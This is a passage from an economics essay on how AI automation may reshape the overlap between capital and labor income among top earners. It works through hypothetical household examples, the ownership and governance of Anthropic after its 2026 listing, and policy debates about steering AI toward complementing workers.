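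Some of the measured capital share may also come from markups, the amount by which firms charge more than their costs. Suppose a company has sales of $100, pays $55 in wages and $30 for equipment, and keeps $15 because it has few competitors. Labor's share is 55 percent. If rivals enter and lower prices reduce sales to $85, labor's share rises to about 65 percent, even though the company uses the same workers and machines. Owners receive the $15 whether it is a markup or a return on equipment, but if it is a markup, a government that wanted to reduce it would need competition policy more than a tax on machines.

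Markups also determine who gains from AI itself. The contract lawyers' tool, which saved a quarter of the work on a $4,000 contract, was worth about $1,000 per contract to the lawyer. A company with the only such tool could charge almost that much. If ten companies sold similar tools that cost $10 per contract to run, the price would fall toward $10. Most of the value would then go to the lawyers or, if the lawyers also competed, to their clients, and very little would be capital income.

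Trammell and Patel make the same point with an imaginary desert, where a few families own all the oases and earn high incomes from water. If the families all keep digging new oases, the price of water falls so far that they earn less than before, and the people who drink it benefit. Trammell and Patel think AI could follow this pattern as long as some important work still needs people. Investors seem to expect AI companies to stay more profitable than that, since they would not pay hundreds of billions of dollars for shares if they thought competition would soon take the profits away. They could be wrong, as investors in new technologies have often been.

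### Who owns the AI companies

The profits that competition does not eliminate go to shareholders, and 42 percent of Americans owned no stock in 2022, according to Trammell and Patel. Ownership of private companies is even more concentrated, because usually only founders, staff and large investors can buy in. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent now.

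Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is an example of how ownership of a leading AI company is divided. It listed on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, at $83 a share. Its IPO filing does not state the total number of shares, but Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, uses other figures in the filing to estimate about 16.9 billion, counting options and other claims that could become shares. The table combines that estimate with holdings reported by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*, and by Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*. The percentages are slightly too high because the company has since issued new shares.

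| Holder | Shares | Portion of the company | Value at $85 a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Google | about 3.7 billion | 22 percent | $316 billion |
| Staff, in options and share awards | about 2.9 billion | 17 percent | about $240 billion |
| Seven founders | about 1.7 billion | 10 percent | $142 billion |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 0.85 billion | 5 percent | $72 billion |
| Others, mainly venture firms and other investors | about 7.8 billion | 46 percent | about $660 billion |

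After the listing, each founder owned between 237 and 241 million shares, worth about $20 billion the next day, and had also sold $280 million worth of shares. All seven have pledged to give 80 percent of their equity to philanthropy, though the pledges are not legally binding. By December 4 the share price was about 45 percent above the offer price, according to Fortune, which would make each stake worth almost $29 billion.

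Anthropic has about 5,300 employees. Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, puts their combined stake at $232 billion, or about $44 million each. This average overstates the typical stake because early employees own far more than recent ones. Cameron quotes an estimate that up to 2,800 employees have more than $10 million and 600 have more than $100 million, which suggests that the typical employee's stake is about $10 million.

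More than 400 venture investors also hold stakes, none of them above 5 percent. Lightspeed Venture Partners led a funding round in March 2025 that valued the company at $61.5 billion. Twenty months later its market value was about $1.1 trillion, roughly eighteen times as much, although part of the increase is new money from investors. The public could buy shares directly only after that rise. This illustrates Trammell and Patel's warning that the best returns are moving into private markets.

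Small investors had an indirect stake in Anthropic. Index funds and pension funds own shares in Amazon and Google's parent company, which have the largest corporate holdings in Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon recorded a gain of $16.8 billion on its position in the first quarter of 2026. Venture firms also invest money for pension plans and university endowments. A teacher with a pension therefore gains something from Anthropic's success, but her share is tiny, and Americans who own no shares and have no pension fund get nothing this way.

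Most of the staff's gains will first appear in income statistics as pay, because exercised stock options count as labor income. An engineer with $10 million in shares that pay no dividends could have no capital income. If she sold them, paid $4 million in tax and put the rest into bonds at 4 percent, she would receive $240,000 a year in interest. If she also kept her job, she would have a high income from both labor and capital.

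## What automation could do to the overlap

An engineer who sells her shares and keeps her job ends up rich in both capital and labor income. A lawyer with a large portfolio who loses most of her fees to software leaves the overlap, because she keeps her dividends but drops out of the top tenth by labor income. Milanovic and Gilman build two scenarios for the American elite from these two kinds of change. They think the outcome depends on whether AI complements highly paid mental work or substitutes for it, and they do not claim to know which it will do. Milanovic (2026) wrote in *Three types of literature regarding the world of AI* that we have mostly seen substitution so far. The pay figures for top earners are more mixed than that suggests.

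### Entrenchment and dissolution

In the scenario that Milanovic and Gilman call "elite entrenchment", doctors, lawyers and engineers keep their jobs while capital's share of income rises. Their portfolios bring in more, and their salaries let them buy shares in growing industries. The overlap rises from about a third to between a half and two-thirds, so out of 1,000 households, 50 to 67 would be in the top tenth for both capital and labor income, compared with 30 now. In the extreme case, the same 100 households would make up both top tenths and would pass their position on to their children through education and inheritance.

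In the other scenario, "class dissolution", the wage premium for lawyers, financiers, consultants and software engineers shrinks, and their households are left with only their portfolios. Large language models are most convincing at the work these professionals do. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed long ago that reasoning is easier for machines than the physical skills that evolution took a billion years to produce. Milanovic and Gilman compare the result of class dissolution to Mexico, where, in their account, the rich don't work.

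Most of these portfolios would not pay for a life of leisure. They bring an average family of four about $82,000 a year, roughly 30 percent more than one median full-time salary. If AI doubled that income, the family would have $164,000, or $41,000 per person. The top 1 percent of capital owners already received nearly $100,000 per person in 2022, according to Milanovic and Gilman. Many families in the overlap would therefore have to keep working, at whatever jobs remained.

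If the lawyers lost their salaries to AI, people in jobs that AI can't do would take their places among the labor-rich. If these newcomers were no more likely than anyone else to be capital-rich, the overlap would fall to about 10 percent rather than to zero.

Milanovic and Gilman say that entrenchment leaves outsiders no way into the group, because inheritance becomes the only route into the top tenth by capital income. But in their account the group grows because well-paid people get in by buying shares out of their salaries. Both claims can be true only if they describe different periods. High earners might save their way into the group for some decades, until the largest fortunes grew too big for anyone to match by saving.

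The scenario also assumes that investing stays profitable. Milanovic, in *Sketching the new dysto-utopian world with massive presence of artificial intelligence*, points out that AI could raise total profits and still lower the average rate of profit, if firms spend so much on it that capital grows faster than profits. If 100 units of capital earn 8 units of profit, and AI adds 80 units of capital and 5 of profit, the rate falls from 8 percent to about 7. But AI also makes some old capital useless. If 50 of the old units become worthless and total profit is still 13, the rate rises to 10 percent, and the owners of those 50 units bear the loss.

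Milanovic describes these people as owning the "wrong" capital, and the effect on the overlap depends on who they are. A family that lives on the rent from one office building could fall out of the capital-rich group if its tenants replaced their staff with software. A surgeon whose fund holds every listed company would lose on some shares and gain on others. If salaried people with diversified portfolios replace owners of a single asset in the capital-rich group, the overlap grows without anyone saving more.

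### The scenarios in numbers

In a hypothetical economy of 1,000 households, the 100 top earners get $250,000 each from work and the other 900 get $60,000 each. A group of 100 capital-rich households also get $150,000 each from capital, and the rest get none. If the overlap between the two groups is 30 percent, the top tenth by total income consists of the 30 households in both groups, with $400,000 each, and the other 70 top earners. Together they receive 31.4 percent of all income.

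The table compares this starting point with three possible changes. In the last one, the old top earners' pay falls to $60,000, and 100 other households, ten of them capital-rich, become the top earners at $90,000.

| | Start | Capital income doubles, wages hold | Capital income doubles, wages hold, overlap reaches 60 percent | Capital income doubles, AI replaces top earners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
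| Overlap | 30 percent | 30 percent | 60 percent | 10 percent |
| Capital share of income | 16 percent | 28 percent | 28 percent | 32 percent |
| Top tenth's share of income | 31.4 percent | 38.3 percent | 43.5 percent | 39.0 percent |
| Gini coefficient | 31.0 | 38.8 | 39.9 | 31.4 |

If capital income doubles and wages hold, the overlap stays the same but the membership of the top tenth changes. The 70 households with ordinary jobs and large portfolios now have incomes of $360,000 and displace the 70 high earners without portfolios, whose pay has not changed. The entrenchment Milanovic and Gilman describe would also raise the overlap. If it rose to 60 percent, the top tenth would receive another 5 percentage points of all income.

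When AI replaces the top earners, the overlap falls by two thirds, but the top tenth's share still rises by almost 8 percentage points. Using the overlap to measure inequality would therefore suggest that inequality had fallen when it had risen.

The Gini coefficient barely changes in this case. Capital income makes up more of total income, which widens the gaps between households, but pay is far more equal, and the two effects nearly cancel. Rockall and colleagues found a similar combination of more equal wages and less equal wealth in their simulation of Britain. Total income falls by about 1 percent in this column because the lost salaries exceed the new capital income. In a real economy, AI would presumably raise output, and if the extra income went to owners, both measures would be higher.

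In the example, portfolios also protect households against the loss of high salaries. The 30 households rich in both capital and labor income lose their high salaries, but their income falls only from $400,000 to $360,000. The income of the 70 high earners without portfolios falls from $250,000 to $60,000. This supports Berman and Milanovic's expectation that people in the overlap are hard to dislodge, though in the United States portfolios would protect only about three in ten of the labor-rich.

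### Why the overlap rises slowly and can fall fast

The American overlap rose by 13 percentage points between 1985 and 2018, or about 0.4 points a year. At that pace it would take about 50 years to go from 30 percent to 50 percent, and more than 90 years to reach two-thirds.

Saving is slow, which would explain the pace if saving is how most people enter the overlap. The idea that workers who save turn into owners goes back to the economist Luigi Pasinetti in 1962, as *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) recounts. A household that saves an amount S every year and reinvests everything at a return of r has, after n years, a capital income of

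S × ((1 + r)^n − 1).

In the example, a household needs $150,000 a year from capital to count as capital-rich. If it saves $50,000 of its $250,000 salary each year at a 5 percent return, it reaches that threshold after 28 years. If it saves $100,000, it takes 19 years. The actual American threshold is probably much lower, since the average capital income of people in the overlap is $82,000 per family of four. A household saving $50,000 a year would reach a $30,000 threshold in ten years.

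AI could raise the threshold while people are still saving to reach it. If the income of existing owners doubles, the threshold in the example rises to $300,000. If their income doubles because the return on capital rises from 5 to 10 percent, the saver's money also grows faster, and she reaches the new threshold in about 20 years. If it doubles because the owners have twice as much capital, with the return still at 5 percent, she needs 40 years, which is longer than most careers.

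Retirement also limits the overlap. A couple might earn top salaries for 35 years and then live for 20 years in retirement. If they become capital-rich after 15 years of work, they are both capital-rich and top earners for 20 years, then only capital-rich for the next 20. If every capital-rich household followed this path, the overlap would be 50 percent. Even if they had been capital-rich from their first day at work, it would be 35/55, or 64 percent. Saving alone would not raise the overlap to two-thirds. People would have to inherit early and also retire later, or spend so much of their capital in retirement that they dropped out of the top tenth.

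Larger portfolios may also shorten careers. A 55-year-old surgeon whose investments bring in $160,000 a year can afford to stop operating, which would take her out of the overlap. But a high enough salary could keep her at work, so the overlap could grow or shrink on net.

Equity pay is the fastest way into the overlap, because employees whose shares multiply in value can become large capital owners without decades of saving, as many of Anthropic's staff have. Berman and Milanovic cite work by Eisfeldt, Falato and Xiaolan, who argue that paying skilled workers in shares has made them "human capitalists".

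But AI companies employ too few people to change the overlap much. One point of overlap is one household in a thousand, or about 130,000 American households. If all of Anthropic's 5,300 or so employees joined the overlap, it would rise by about 0.04 points. Equity pay would have to become normal for hundreds of thousands of doctors, lawyers and managers before it made a visible difference. Milanovic and Gilman place the "few thousand people who own the models" at the very top of their future society, but this group is also too small to affect the overlap, even if its fortunes grew a hundredfold.

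Two other forces make it harder for high earners to catch up with large capital owners. Trammell and Patel cite Piketty's finding that from 1980 to 2010 the largest American university endowments earned the highest returns, because bigger funds can hire better managers and choose from more investments. Larger fortunes grow faster than a doctor's $300,000 in an index fund. High asset prices are the other obstacle. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* describes a model by Caballero in which AI shifts income to capital, richer people save more, and higher asset values help keep the economy in that state. Higher prices immediately benefit people who already own shares, but they reduce the income that people still buying get for each dollar they invest.

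Berman and Milanovic expect the overlap to rise further in the next generation, whatever caused the first rise, because capital-rich families can pay for the education that leads to high salaries. This process also takes decades, and it works only if education still leads to high salaries.

These delays don't apply to a fall in the overlap. If firms stop paying a premium for legal or financial analysis, the top tenth by labor income changes within a year or two. Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that the length of the tasks AI can reliably do doubles every seven months, which is very fast compared with 28 years of saving, so entrenchment may not have time to happen. If AI complemented top earners for ten years and then replaced them, the overlap would gain about 4 points at its historical pace and could then lose 20.

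Households that saved during those ten years would still be better off than those that did not. Someone who expects AI to take over her work in a decade has a strong reason to save more now. If many high earners did this, the overlap would rise faster than it has in the past.

### Why the overlap matters less near full automation

Growiec and colleagues provide a formula that shows how much the overlap contributes to inequality at each stage of automation. Their full version includes taxes, foreign owners and a separate term for income from AI software. With only capital and labor, and no taxes, it becomes

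Var(y) = π² × Var(k) + (1 − π)² × Var(h) + 2π(1 − π) × Cov(k, h).

Here y is a household's total income, k its capital income and h its labor income, each divided by the average of that type of income across all households. π is the capital share of all income. Var, the variance, measures how widely households are spread around the average. Cov, the covariance, is positive if households with high capital income also tend to have high labor income.

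The overlap enters through the covariance. In the example of 1,000 households the link is exact. The pay gap between top earners and others is $190,000, or about 2.4 times average pay, and

Cov(k, h) = 2.4 × (overlap − 0.10).

At an overlap of 10 percent, the level expected by chance, the covariance is zero and the last term vanishes. At 30 percent it is 0.48.

The formula multiplies the covariance by 2π(1 − π). This weight is 0.42 when capital gets 30 percent of all income, reaches its maximum of 0.50 when capital gets half, and drops to 0.095 when capital gets 95 percent. The table applies the formula to the example, changing only the capital share and keeping the overlap at 30 percent.

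| Capital share | Weight on the covariance | Part from capital income | Part from labor income | Part from the overlap | Overlap's part of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 percent (start) | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 18 percent |
| 30 percent | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 16 percent |
| 50 percent | 0.50 | 2.25 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 9 percent |
| 95 percent | 0.095 | 8.12 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.6 percent |

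The overlap adds most to inequality in the middle of the transition, when about half of all income comes from work and half from capital. Near full automation it adds almost nothing. Its share of total inequality starts to shrink earlier, because capital income is so unequal that it outweighs the other sources of inequality as its share of income grows.

The effect of entrenchment therefore depends on when it happens. If the overlap rose from 30 to 60 percent while capital received half of all income, the variance in the example would increase by about 14 percent, compared with less than 1 percent if capital received 95 percent of income. Since saving is slow, the overlap could peak when capital's share is already so high that the overlap barely affects the variance.

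Growiec and colleagues assume that, without new policies, only the shares of income change, while the spread of each kind of income and the correlation between them stay the same. Milanovic and Gilman's scenarios are mainly about the correlation. The example suggests that the capital share matters more than the correlation in the long run. When capital receives 95 percent of all income, capital income alone contributes 8.1 to the variance, and even an overlap of 100 percent would add only about 0.2.

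Growiec and colleagues expect transformative AI to push capital's share of income toward 100 percent. AI can do the thinking and software is easy to copy, so hardware such as chips and robots would limit production, and its owners would collect nearly all the income. Salaries would no longer affect income inequality, which would equal the inequality of capital income. During the transition, inequality could rise above that level, because a few companies own the leading AI models and ownership of those companies is more concentrated than ownership of capital in general.

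### Unequal access to good investments

The formula takes the distribution of capital as given. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* cites a model by the economists Bond and Kremens of how distribution changes as automation approaches completeness if people face different obstacles in financial markets. In the model, unequal access to good investments splits the population into capitalists and workers.

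This can happen even if everybody starts out alike, with the same talent and thrift. Suppose people value a dollar next year 5 percent less than a dollar today. Those who can invest at 7 percent have a reason to keep saving, and their fortunes grow. Those who can get only 4 percent do better by spending their money now, so they end up living on their wages. Given time, this difference of 3 percentage points is enough to separate the two groups completely.

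Although this looks like classical capitalism, the overlap could still be high, because a capitalist in this sense may also have a job. The overlap depends on how people get access to the good investments. If access comes with well-paid work, as it does for partners in investment funds and staff with shares in private AI companies, the people with the best returns are also top earners, and the overlap is high. If access comes with family wealth, many of the capital-rich may have no reason to work, and the overlap is low.

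Milanovic and Gilman's entrenchment depends on a high salary being enough to buy into the growing industries. The public could buy Anthropic's shares only after most of the rise in their price, which suggests that a high salary often isn't enough. An orthopedic surgeon and an AI researcher may earn the same salary and save the same amount, but only the researcher could invest early. Unequal access could therefore divide the people now in the overlap, with some getting further ahead and the rest falling behind the new capital owners even while they still have their salaries.

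### A high-overlap country and a low-overlap country

The same change in technology would affect the United States and Mexico differently, because high earners in the two countries have different amounts of capital to rely on. Both columns of the next table use the incomes of the 1,000 households above, and only the starting overlap differs. It is 30 percent in the first column, as in the United States, and 8 percent in the second, as in Mexico and Brazil.

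| Top tenth's share of income | Overlap of 30 percent at the start | Overlap of 8 percent at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 31.4 percent | 27.9 percent |
| Capital income doubles, wages hold | 38.3 percent | 34.4 percent |
| Capital income doubles, AI replaces top earners | 39.0 percent | 39.0 percent |

If wages hold, the top tenth gains 6 to 7 points in both countries. If AI replaces the top earners, the top tenth gains 11 points in the low-overlap country and just under 8 in the other. Nearly all high earners in the low-overlap country had no portfolio, so they lose their places in the top tenth to people who live mainly from capital. The country's overlap hardly changes, though, because it was already close to the level expected by chance and ends up at 10 percent. Someone looking only at the overlap could therefore easily miss class dissolution in Mexico or Brazil.

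Automation would also hurt a larger share of professionals in Mexico than in the United States, because about 92% of well-paid Mexican families would have no large capital income to replace a lost salary, compared with about 70% of American ones.

However, automation might replace workers later in lower-wage countries such as Mexico, because firms gain most from replacing expensive workers and a Mexican accountant costs much less than an American one. Milanovic restricts his sketch to richer and more technologically advanced societies and thinks that others may keep a more familiar class structure. Software that costs nearly the same everywhere could shorten the delay, since a subscription that is cheap compared with an American salary may still be cheap compared with a Mexican one.

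Entrenchment would also look different in the United States and Mexico. The United States already has a large group with high salaries, substantial portfolios and easy access to the stock market where the leading AI companies are listed, so its overlap would rise from 30 percent as more people joined that group. In Mexico, a large group like this would first have to form.

Mexico's measured overlap could rise very quickly, though, if a few hundred thousand professionals opened savings accounts with $10,000 each. Only about 3 percent of Mexicans report at least $100 a year of capital income, and a family of four with such an account would receive $125 per person at 5 percent interest. None of these professionals could live on the interest. An increase in the American overlap would be better evidence of entrenchment, because the amounts involved are much larger.

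The two countries also differ in who owns the AI. In Growiec and colleagues' model, profits that go to foreign owners drop out of the domestic income distribution. If a country produces 100, split evenly between labor and capital, and foreigners own half the capital, residents receive 75, and capital makes up a third of their income instead of half. Inequality among residents looks milder because many of the people who gain most live elsewhere. Growiec and colleagues remark that domestic inequality is the same whether these gains go to foreigners or to an AI that acts for itself.

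*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models countries that own AI, such as the United States, separately from countries that pay for it, such as the United Kingdom. In the simulation, firms in a country that imports AI pay license fees abroad equal to about an eighth of output, and foreign owners gradually acquire about 70 percent of the capital stock. If the fees grow as automation spreads, foreigners end up with almost all of it. These numbers depend on the model's assumptions, and Wossnig presents them as comparisons between policies, not forecasts. But Mexico and Brazil would also import AI, and foreign owners could displace their capital owners in the same way.

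That would weaken both of Milanovic and Gilman's scenarios in a low-overlap country. Under dissolution, the local rich would live off their portfolios but own a shrinking share of the capital. Under entrenchment, well-paid professionals would have to buy shares in AI companies listed abroad. Growiec and colleagues leave income from foreign investments out of their model, but American shares may be the most direct way for a lawyer in Mexico City or São Paulo to own part of the technology that could replace her.

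Countries with little capital have so far been able to grow by attracting investors who wanted cheaper workers. Trammell and Patel think this catch-up would end under full automation, because investors who don't need workers gain nothing from low wages. Mexico's position would then depend on how much capital its residents owned, at home or abroad, and very little on how many of those owners were also well paid.

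## Who decides how AI is deployed

Whether AI replaces well-paid professionals or makes their work more valuable depends partly on what people choose to build and buy. Many of the people who make or influence these choices earn a salary and also own investments, so automation may reduce their pay while increasing their investment returns.

### What a household stands to gain

A household gains from automation if

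capital part of its income × percentage rise in capital income > labor part × percentage fall in pay.

A surgeon who gets 80 percent of her income from work and 20 percent from capital loses 8 percent of her income if her pay falls by 10 percent. Her capital income would have to rise by 40 percent to make up the loss.

The table applies this condition to the four groups, using the incomes of the hypothetical 1,000 households.

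| Group | Income from work | Income from capital | Labor part | Rise in capital income that offsets a 10 percent pay cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich in both | $250,000 | $150,000 | 62.5 percent | 17 percent |
| Capital-rich only | $60,000 | $150,000 | 29 percent | 4 percent |
| Labor-rich only | $250,000 | $0 | 100 percent | No rise is enough |
| Neither | $60,000 | $0 | 100 percent | No rise is enough |

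If AI cut all pay by 10 percent and raised all capital income by 10 percent, only households that are capital-rich but not labor-rich would gain.

Most real portfolios in the overlap are smaller than this. The average American family of four in the overlap gets about $82,000 a year from capital, so with a $250,000 salary it would need a rise of about 30 percent to break even. In rich countries outside the Nordic group, the top tenth by total income gets only 7.4 percent of its income from capital in household surveys, so it would need a rise of 125 percent. The true figure is lower, because surveys miss a lot of capital income, but most people in the top tenth still depend far more on their pay than on their investments.

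Age matters too, so two surgeons with identical incomes can want opposite things. Suppose each earns $400,000 from work and $100,000 from capital, and AI cuts their pay by 10 percent but raises their capital income by 20 percent. Each loses $20,000 a year while working and gains $20,000 a year once retired. A 35-year-old with 30 years of work and 20 of retirement ahead loses $200,000 in total. A 62-year-old with three years of work and 20 of retirement ahead gains $340,000.

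Having a stake in automation does not give a household any say over it. The people with the most say often have it because they hold a particular share, job or license.

### Founders, boards and shareholders

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 shows how separate control of a company can be from its ownership. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the company's five classes of shares, based on its filing. A single Class F share, owned jointly by the seven founders, carries 50.1 percent of the votes and no right to profits. Another share belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small independent body that elects most of the board.

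| Holder | Portion of the company | Say in its decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Seven founders | about 10 percent | 50.1 percent of shareholder votes, which lets them elect three directors, plus the votes on their ordinary shares |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects four of the seven directors |
| Amazon and Google | about 22 percent | No votes, except where the law requires them |
| Other shareholders, including the public | Most of the rest | Part of the remaining 49.9 percent of votes |

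Four of the seven founders can decide almost any shareholder vote. If fewer than four agree, their special share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares. A founder can give away 98 percent of her ordinary shares and keep her part of the controlling vote. The filing warns public shareholders that they generally won't be able to affect the outcome of a vote.

The founders' financial stake in automation comes almost entirely from their capital. A 1 percent rise in the share price adds about $200 million to each founder's holding, or about $40 million if they give away 80 percent of their shares as they have pledged. But because their votes don't depend on how much they own, they can also act on other motives, such as a concern for safety. Anthropic is a public benefit company, which lets its directors weigh a public mission against profit without investors being able to sue them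 for it.

The trustees get no income from the trust's share. The current four are a former charity evaluator, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, the head of a national security think tank and a physicist, and they choose their own successors. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting, one of the four directors the trust appoints is subject to a check. When the trust appoints that director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, a board committee can withhold approval and put the decision to a staff vote. Anthropic's employees therefore have a formal say over one of the board's seven seats.

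Special share classes are common in the technology industry. Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and Evan Spiegel at Snap also have extra votes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of shares, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cites. Large investors have fought the practice for years but keep buying the shares. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one share class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. This doesn't prove that founder control raises returns, since founders of the most promising companies are in the best position to demand it.

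Even when shares carry votes, the people whose money is invested usually don't cast them. If a surgeon owns an index fund, the fund's manager votes the shares. In November 2025, Tesla's shareholders approved a pay package for Elon Musk worth up to about $1 trillion, with more than 75 percent of votes in favor. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which invests for the whole Norwegian population, voted against it. One of the package's goals is the delivery of a million humanoid robots, so it rewards Musk for deploying machines that could replace workers, including workers whose retirement savings are in funds that voted for it.

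Developers also influence the pace of automation through their prices. Jackson and Kanik compare a competitive AI industry with a monopoly. The monopolist charges more, so other firms adopt less AI and the workers who compete with AI lose less pay, but total output is also lower. The monopolist protects these workers only as a side effect of maximizing its profit, which grows as AI becomes more productive.

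### Employers, professions, customers and governments

The firms that buy AI make most of the decisions about which jobs to automate. In September 2025 Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, said the company had cut its customer support staff from about 9,000 to 5,000 because AI agents now did much of the work. Few of these employees would have been top earners. Firms save more by replacing highly paid workers, but support work was easier to automate.

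Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) argue in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* that managers can also profit from automation that makes the economy poorer. Suppose a firm's output is worth 100, and its specialists receive 50 although they could earn only 30 elsewhere. A machine lets anyone do their work for a wage of 30, but output falls to 90. Shareholders now get 60 instead of 50, so the firm buys the machine even though the specialists lose 20. Managers facing a hostile union may accept the same trade to depend less on the union.

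Professions can use the law to resist AI. In August 2025 Illinois banned companies from offering therapy by AI, with support from the state's association of social workers. Licensed therapists may still use AI for administrative work, so they keep the expert part of their job while software can do the paperwork. In Autor's account, that combination raises pay. The law also protects patients from bad advice, and it is hard to tell how much of the support for such a law comes from concern for patients and how much from concern for pay.

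Customers influence deployment by spending, so a household that spends $400,000 has almost seven times the influence of one that spends $60,000. In 2025 the Swedish payments company Klarna, which had boasted about replacing support staff with a chatbot, began recruiting people again. Its chief executive said cutting costs had lowered quality and customers should always be able to reach a person. If rich customers will pay extra for a human doctor or adviser, their demand protects some professional work, and that demand grows as income concentrates at the top. But companies like Salesforce are customers of AI developers, and if they mainly want to cut costs, developers will build for that.

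Governments act as customers, employers and regulators. The US Patent and Trademark Office chose a search tool that finds documents similar to those an examiner has already marked as relevant. By June 2024, almost 80 percent of its examiners had used at least one AI search feature. Acemoglu and colleagues tentatively call the tool good for workers because it leaves examiners more time to judge inventions.

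Governments have also put direct pressure on developers. The US Department of War gave Anthropic a supply-chain designation, and in August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that this was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The ruling leaves governments free to choose their suppliers but limits their use of that power to punish a company.

### Can technology be steered toward complementing workers?

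Some economists think governments should influence the kinds of AI that companies build. In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) work out when this helps workers. In their framework, an invention's value to workers depends on whether it complements labor, how much the affected workers earn compared with others, and labor's share in producing the goods concerned. A society that cares most about its poorer members would therefore worry more about a tool that replaces cleaners than about one that replaces surgeons.

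Korinek and Stiglitz find that steering technology is more useful when a country's safety net is less efficient. Suppose one technology would raise owners' income by 15 and lower workers' by 5, and another would raise both by 3. If the government can transfer money without waste, it should choose the first and transfer 8 from owners to workers, which leaves workers 3 better off and owners 7 better off. But taxes discourage some investment, and transfers cost money to administer. If more than a third of each dollar is lost, giving workers the same gain of 3 leaves owners with less than they would have under the second technology, so steering is the better policy.

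As AI improves, the case for steering first grows stronger and then weaker. If the first technology raised owners' income by 50 and lowered workers' by 10, and the second raised both by 6, transferring 16 from owners to workers would leave workers as well off as under the second. Owners could afford this even if 60 percent of the money were lost in the transfer. Once machines can do most work far more cheaply than people, preserving jobs for people becomes too wasteful. Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that policy should then shift toward redistribution, and that any remaining steering should aim more at human well-being than at labor productivity.

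Acemoglu and colleagues are more confident that AI can be steered. They call a technology pro-worker if it makes people's skills more valuable by expanding what they can do. Their example is aircraft mechanics, who earned a median of $79,000 in the United States in 2024. One hypothetical tool would guide an untrained person through a repair, so airlines would no longer need trained mechanics. Another would help trained mechanics diagnose harder faults and practice on simulated cases. Airlines could buy either. Acemoglu and colleagues think companies invest too little in the second kind, partly because the leading developers built their businesses around selling automation and partly because AI researchers prize machines that outperform people at everything.

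Researchers also steer AI through the tests they set. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) observes that economic models usually explain the direction of technology by prices or policy, and seldom include publication norms, leaderboards and benchmarks. If medical benchmarks scored doctors and models working together instead of models alone, they would reward developers for building AI that complements doctors rather than replaces them.

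The economist Joshua Gans doubts that anyone knows enough to steer AI well. He thinks the definition of pro-worker AI contradicts itself, because a tool that gives more workers a skill also makes that skill less scarce and so less valuable. Schools have the same effect, and people don't usually call them anti-worker. He also thinks Acemoglu and colleagues don't tie their nine proposed policies, which include tax reform and looser licensing rules, to any specific market failure. This criticism goes too far, since the case of the firm that buys a machine and lowers output is an ordinary market failure. But his doubt that anyone can predict well enough to steer AI is a strong point. Acemoglu and colleagues compare an app that coaches cleaners with the app Amazon uses to manage and dismiss delivery drivers. They guess that the technology is much the same, and admit that they can't forecast which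 use will prevail.

Others object that steering can only delay automation. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, argue that inventions appear soon after they become possible. In 1886, for example, an American and a Frenchman independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminum. Countries could do without nuclear power because they had coal and gas, but many built nuclear weapons, which had no substitute. They argue that AI that can do whole jobs also has no substitute, because a cleaner with a better vacuum can still clean only one room at a time, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms. They add that slowing automation would postpone medical cures and faster growth.

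Besiroglu has a stake in the essay's argument. He started the company Mechanize to pursue the "full automation of all work", as Dyos (2025) reported in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*, and the essay ends with a job advertisement. That doesn't make the argument wrong. The Cosmos Institute replies that people have steered technology before, and it wants an AI equivalent of renewable energy, a powerful alternative that keeps people involved. Simultaneous discovery is good evidence that somebody will invent a thing, but weaker evidence of how quickly firms will adopt it or on what terms.

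Even a delay would matter to many households, because ten more years of high pay could give some professionals time to become capital owners. It would do little for people who can't save, and it would harm patients who needed the new medicines.

### Would people rich in both hold automation back?

People who are rich from both work and capital could restrain automation because it threatens their salaries, or favor it because it raises their dividends. The stake condition suggests that they would restrain it in some places and favor it in others.

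Suppose AI can automate ten professions, and each automation raises capital income by 4 percent for all owners and cuts pay in the affected profession by 10 percent. Consider a surgeon who gets 80 percent of her income from labor and the rest from capital. Her income rises by 0.8 percent when AI automates another profession, such as law or accounting, and falls by 7.2 percent when it automates surgery. She breaks even if AI automates all ten professions and gains 7.2 percent if it automates only the other nine. Her best policy is therefore to support automation in general but oppose it in surgery.

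In classical capitalism, the rich live only from capital and have no salaries to protect, so they gain from automation in any job. When many capital owners are also top earners, the rich have a reason to slow automation, but only in their own jobs, and only some of them have the means. Doctors and lawyers have licensing rules that software engineers and consultants lack. If the licensed professions protect themselves, automation will first affect other well-paid workers and people with no investments.

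In *New Capitalism II*, Milanovic describes the group that is rich in both capital and labor income, about 3 percent of Americans. He says they strongly favor private property and low taxes on capital because they are both workers and capitalists. He also thinks they believe they deserve their high incomes, since they studied and work hard, and forget that some of the money comes from what they own. This is plausible, but he offers no survey of their opinions. A surgeon who earns most of her income from work might defend capital out of conviction, or because she expects to live on her investments later.

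### What wealthy people and technology founders want

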